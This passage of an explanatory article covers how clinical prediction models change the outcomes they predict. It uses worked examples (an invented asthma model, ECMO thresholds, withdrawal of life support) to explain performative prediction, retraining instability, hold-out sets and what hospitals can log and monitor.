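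The invented hospital would probably retrain its asthma model after the first disastrous year. The next table shows what would happen over four years, with 2,000 similar patients each year and the same 8% threshold.

| Year | Predicted risk, asthma | Predicted risk, no asthma | Who gets intensive care | Deaths | AUC on training records | AUC in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4% | 9.3% | Patients without asthma | 280 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
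| 2 | 25% | 3.0% | Asthmatics | 158 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 3.8% | 12% | Patients without asthma | 280 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 25% | 3.0% | Asthmatics | 158 | 0.73 | 0.36 |

Each model fits the previous year's deaths exactly but is badly wrong as soon as the hospital uses it. For as long as the hospital keeps retraining, it alternates between a good policy and a terrible one. The AUC can't be used to tell the two apart, because it falls sharply every time the hospital deploys a new model. It falls in both the first year, when deaths rise by 123, and the second, when they drop by 122.

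When doctors instead withhold treatment because a model predicts a poor outcome, retraining can lower the predicted chance of survival further. Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical model for choosing who gets ECMO, a machine that takes over from the heart and lungs. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. For a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, a model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts 9%. From 2020 to 2025, patients like this don't get ECMO, and they die. The developer retrains the model on those deaths, and it now predicts 0%.

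In this case the predictions don't change back. The new model fits the records perfectly, and the records give no reason to try ECMO again. If the machines improve enough to save a quarter of these patients, the hospital won't find out. The radiotherapy model would stabilize in the same way. Retrained on the new outcomes, it would predict 60% and 20% survival with perfect calibration and an AUC of 0.71, scoring better than the original on both measures.

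A hospital can permanently exclude a group of patients from ECMO because of a chance error in their estimated survival. Suppose their real survival with ECMO is 11%, just above the 10% cut-off. With records of only 50 such patients, the estimate would typically be off by about 4 percentage points, so it could easily fall below the cut-off. The hospital would then stop treating these patients and see no new outcomes that could correct the estimate, whereas if the estimate were too high, it would keep treating them and learn how they do.

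The evidence that retraining harms accuracy in real hospitals is still mostly indirect. Akhil Vaid of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and colleagues simulated retraining using data on 130,000 critical care admissions in two health systems. According to HealthDay (2023), a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after retraining. Specificity here is the share of survivors whom the model correctly rates as low-risk, so a loss means more false alarms.

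Using one model can also spoil the data for another. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that the mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity after a kidney injury model had been in use. When the hospital used both at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. In practice, the size of these losses would depend on how staff respond and how well the treatments work, and researchers have to assume both in a simulation.

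### Performative prediction

The general study of these feedback effects is called *performative prediction*, a term from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020). A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) distinguishes this from Goodhart's law because it can happen without anyone manipulating a measure.

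Ordinary training treats the data as fixed. Here, the data depend on the model. If θ stands for a model's settings, D(θ) is the distribution of patients and outcomes that results when people act on that model. The *performative risk* is the model's average prediction error on the data its own use produces:

PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on D(θ)

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it fits D(θ) better than any other model, so that retraining on the new data gives back the same model. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that these conditions differ. In one case of their example, the coin would come up heads 70% of the time without a forecast, and the chance of heads rises by 2 percentage points for every 10 points that the forecast probability of heads is above 50%.

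| | Forecast of heads | Actual chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable model | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal model | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable forecast is exactly right. The optimal forecast is overconfident, but it has a lower error because it pushes the coin towards heads, which makes the outcome easier to predict. If heads stands for death, the optimal model lowers its error by causing deaths. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal, and they develop ways to minimise performative risk directly. A hospital should be wary of minimising that risk when the loss measures only prediction error.

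Retraining leads to a stable model when the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. The invented hospital's 8% threshold violates the last condition, because moving a group's prediction from 7.9% to 8.1% changes the whole group's treatment.

If staff respond gradually, the predictions can settle. Suppose staff choose patients for intensive care by lottery, and the share they send from each group is three times the group's predicted risk, so they send 30% of a group whose predicted risk is 10%. The model first predicts a risk of 6.4% for asthmatics. Retraining it repeatedly gives 20.9%, 11.7%, 17.6% and 13.8%, with smaller and smaller swings around 15.3%.

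The swings shrink because each extra point of predicted risk sends another 3% of asthmatics to intensive care, which lowers their actual risk by only 0.64 points. If the share sent there were five times the predicted risk, each extra point would lower the actual risk by 1.06 points, and the swings would grow until the prediction alternated between 3.8% and 21%. Liley and colleagues prove a general version of this result for models whose higher scores lead to more treatment. Repeated retraining can't settle if an extra point of predicted risk lowers the actual risk by a point or more near the balance, unless the model happens to start exactly there.

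Even a stable model doesn't guarantee good care. In the gradual example, the model's predictions settle at 15.3% for asthmatics and 9.4% for other patients, and both are exactly right. The hospital uses 742 intensive care places, and about 247 of the 2,000 patients die. If the hospital gave the same 742 places to asthmatics, again by lottery, about 213 would die. Retraining can't lead the hospital to this policy, because it only makes predictions agree with outcomes and doesn't compare different ways of using the beds.

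The hospital's actual goal is to have as few bad outcomes as possible for a fixed amount of treatment, which Liley and colleagues state as a separate problem. Their counterexample shows that repeated retraining doesn't always solve it, even when the predictions converge. They also show that a better method of fitting the model can perform worse in use, which could lead a hospital to reject an improvement.

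### Withdrawing life support

A prediction that a patient will die is especially hard to prove wrong if doctors stop treatment because of it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives this as an example of a self-fulfilling prediction. A high predicted risk of death can lead doctors to replace life-saving treatment with supportive care, and this change can then cause the death.

Doctors face this decision when a patient remains in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Even a correct forecast can be wrong about an individual patient. *What every intensivist should know about prognostic scoring systems and risk-adjusted mortality* explains that if 1,000 patients each have a predicted mortality of 90%, about 100 of them will survive, just as the model predicted.

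Suppose doctors withdraw life support from 500 of these 1,000 patients, chosen as if at random, and all 500 die. Of the other 500, 450 die. Overall mortality is now 95%, so the original forecast of mortality looks slightly too low, and a retrained model would predict 95%. If doctors responded by withdrawing support from 750 of the next 1,000 patients, mortality would reach 97.5%. If they withdrew support from everyone, mortality would be 100%.

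The same problem affects research on single warning signs, such as an abnormal brain scan. If doctors withdraw life support from every patient with the sign, none of them can recover, and the sign looks completely reliable even if it has no predictive value. A fair test needs patients whose doctors didn't know the result, or whose treatment continued long enough for a recovery to show.

In the invented case, about 50 of the 500 patients would have survived with continued life support. That number is much harder to estimate for real patients, because doctors and families are more likely to continue support when a patient seems to have a better chance. Comparing the other patients with those who stayed on support can therefore overestimate how many of them could have lived. The true number could still be substantial, and a prognostic model's good accuracy would not be evidence that it is small.

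Not every such withdrawal is a mistake, because some patients wouldn't have wanted to live with severe brain damage. For these patients, survival alone is the wrong outcome to count, which is a reason to record why doctors stopped treatment as well as when.

### Keeping some patients outside the loop

One way to protect future training data is to leave some patients unscored. Liley and colleagues suggest choosing a random *hold-out set* of patients in each period. Without a score to affect these patients' care, the developer can train the next model on their data. If the score is useful, these patients lose its benefit, an ethical problem the researchers acknowledge.

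A hold-out set wouldn't fix the asthma error, because it removes the effect of the model but not the effect of the doctors' own decisions. In the mathematical model that Liley and colleagues use, nobody intervenes until there is a score, but doctors in the invented hospital were already sending most asthmatics to intensive care. They would do the same with unscored patients, and a model trained on those patients would again predict 6.4% for asthmatics and 9.3% for everyone else. To estimate untreated risk, the developer would still have to account for treatment among the unscored patients.

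Another approach keeps the old score in use and adds a new one. In the flu example, the first score would continue to trigger vaccination, and the second would measure the risk that remains. Liley and colleagues call this *successive adjuvancy*, though they note that this part of their work was not peer-reviewed. In the invented hospital, patients without asthma would keep their places from the first year, and the second score would add all the asthmatics. Deaths would fall to 68, but the hospital would need 2,000 places. The researchers warn that the cost of this method can grow without limit.

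Knowing in advance whether predictions affect outcomes at all would help. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose a test that assigns predictions at random and compares the two groups' outcomes. By their formula, the test needs about 336 people per group if the outcome occurs in 10% of one group and 15% of the other, and about 1,880 per group if the rates are 10% and 12%. These are minimum figures, since tests of these sizes would detect the difference only about half the time.

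The test also assumes that predictions have the same effect on everyone, so opposite effects in two groups could cancel out. Its main drawback in a hospital is ethical, because doctors would act on made-up forecasts about patients. Randomly showing or hiding a real score, as in the trials described earlier, is easier to defend. It tests whether this particular model changes outcomes, which is usually what the hospital needs to know.

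### What to log and monitor

To understand a model in use, a hospital needs to keep each patient's prediction, treatment and outcome together. If it stores only predictions and outcomes, it can calculate the AUC and calibration, but it can't tell whether a patient flagged as high-risk survived because of treatment or would have survived without it.

The log should store the prediction as staff saw it, with the time, the model version and its input data, and record whether anyone looked at the score. It should also record what staff did and when, including any treatment they withheld or withdrew and any case where they overrode the model. Other models that influenced the same patient's care should be logged too, since the kidney model in the simulation affected the accuracy of the mortality model.

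Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's advice. If clinicians nearly always follow it and the model appears to overestimate risk, the treatment may be working. According to ACP Internist, the researchers who ran the simulation also called for tracking how and when predictions influence decisions, because most of the proposed remedies depend on that information.

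Van Amsterdam and colleagues find that guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency on monitoring models after deployment mainly concerns predictive performance. The researchers want hospitals to monitor changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes, although a before-and-after comparison is only weak evidence that the model caused a change.

Changes in treatment show up before changes in outcomes. In the invented hospital, the share of asthmatics sent to intensive care falls from 84% to zero on the day the model goes live. A weekly count of treatment by group would show this before many patients had died. In the radiotherapy example, the centre could see at once that patients with fast-growing tumours had stopped getting treatment, but would have to wait six months to measure their survival.

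A complete log can also stop the cycle of retraining. After two years, the invented hospital has records of each group both with and without intensive care.

| | Risk with intensive care | Risk without intensive care | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 3.8% (year 2) | 25% (year 1) | 21.2 points |
| No asthma | 3.0% (year 1) | 12% (year 2) | 9.0 points |

A developer who retrains on the latest labels alone will go back to denying asthmatics intensive care in the third year. With data on which patients were treated, the developer can also see that asthmatics benefit more than twice as much from intensive care, and can keep the second year's policy. This comparison is valid only if similar patients arrived in both years and staff followed the rule. If staff made exceptions for the most severe cases, the untreated patients would again be the milder ones, and the developer would need the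 log of exceptions to correct for this.

The hospital's original records included severity and treatment, so it could have used standardisation to get the same four risks before it deployed the model, instead of learning them from the first year's deaths.
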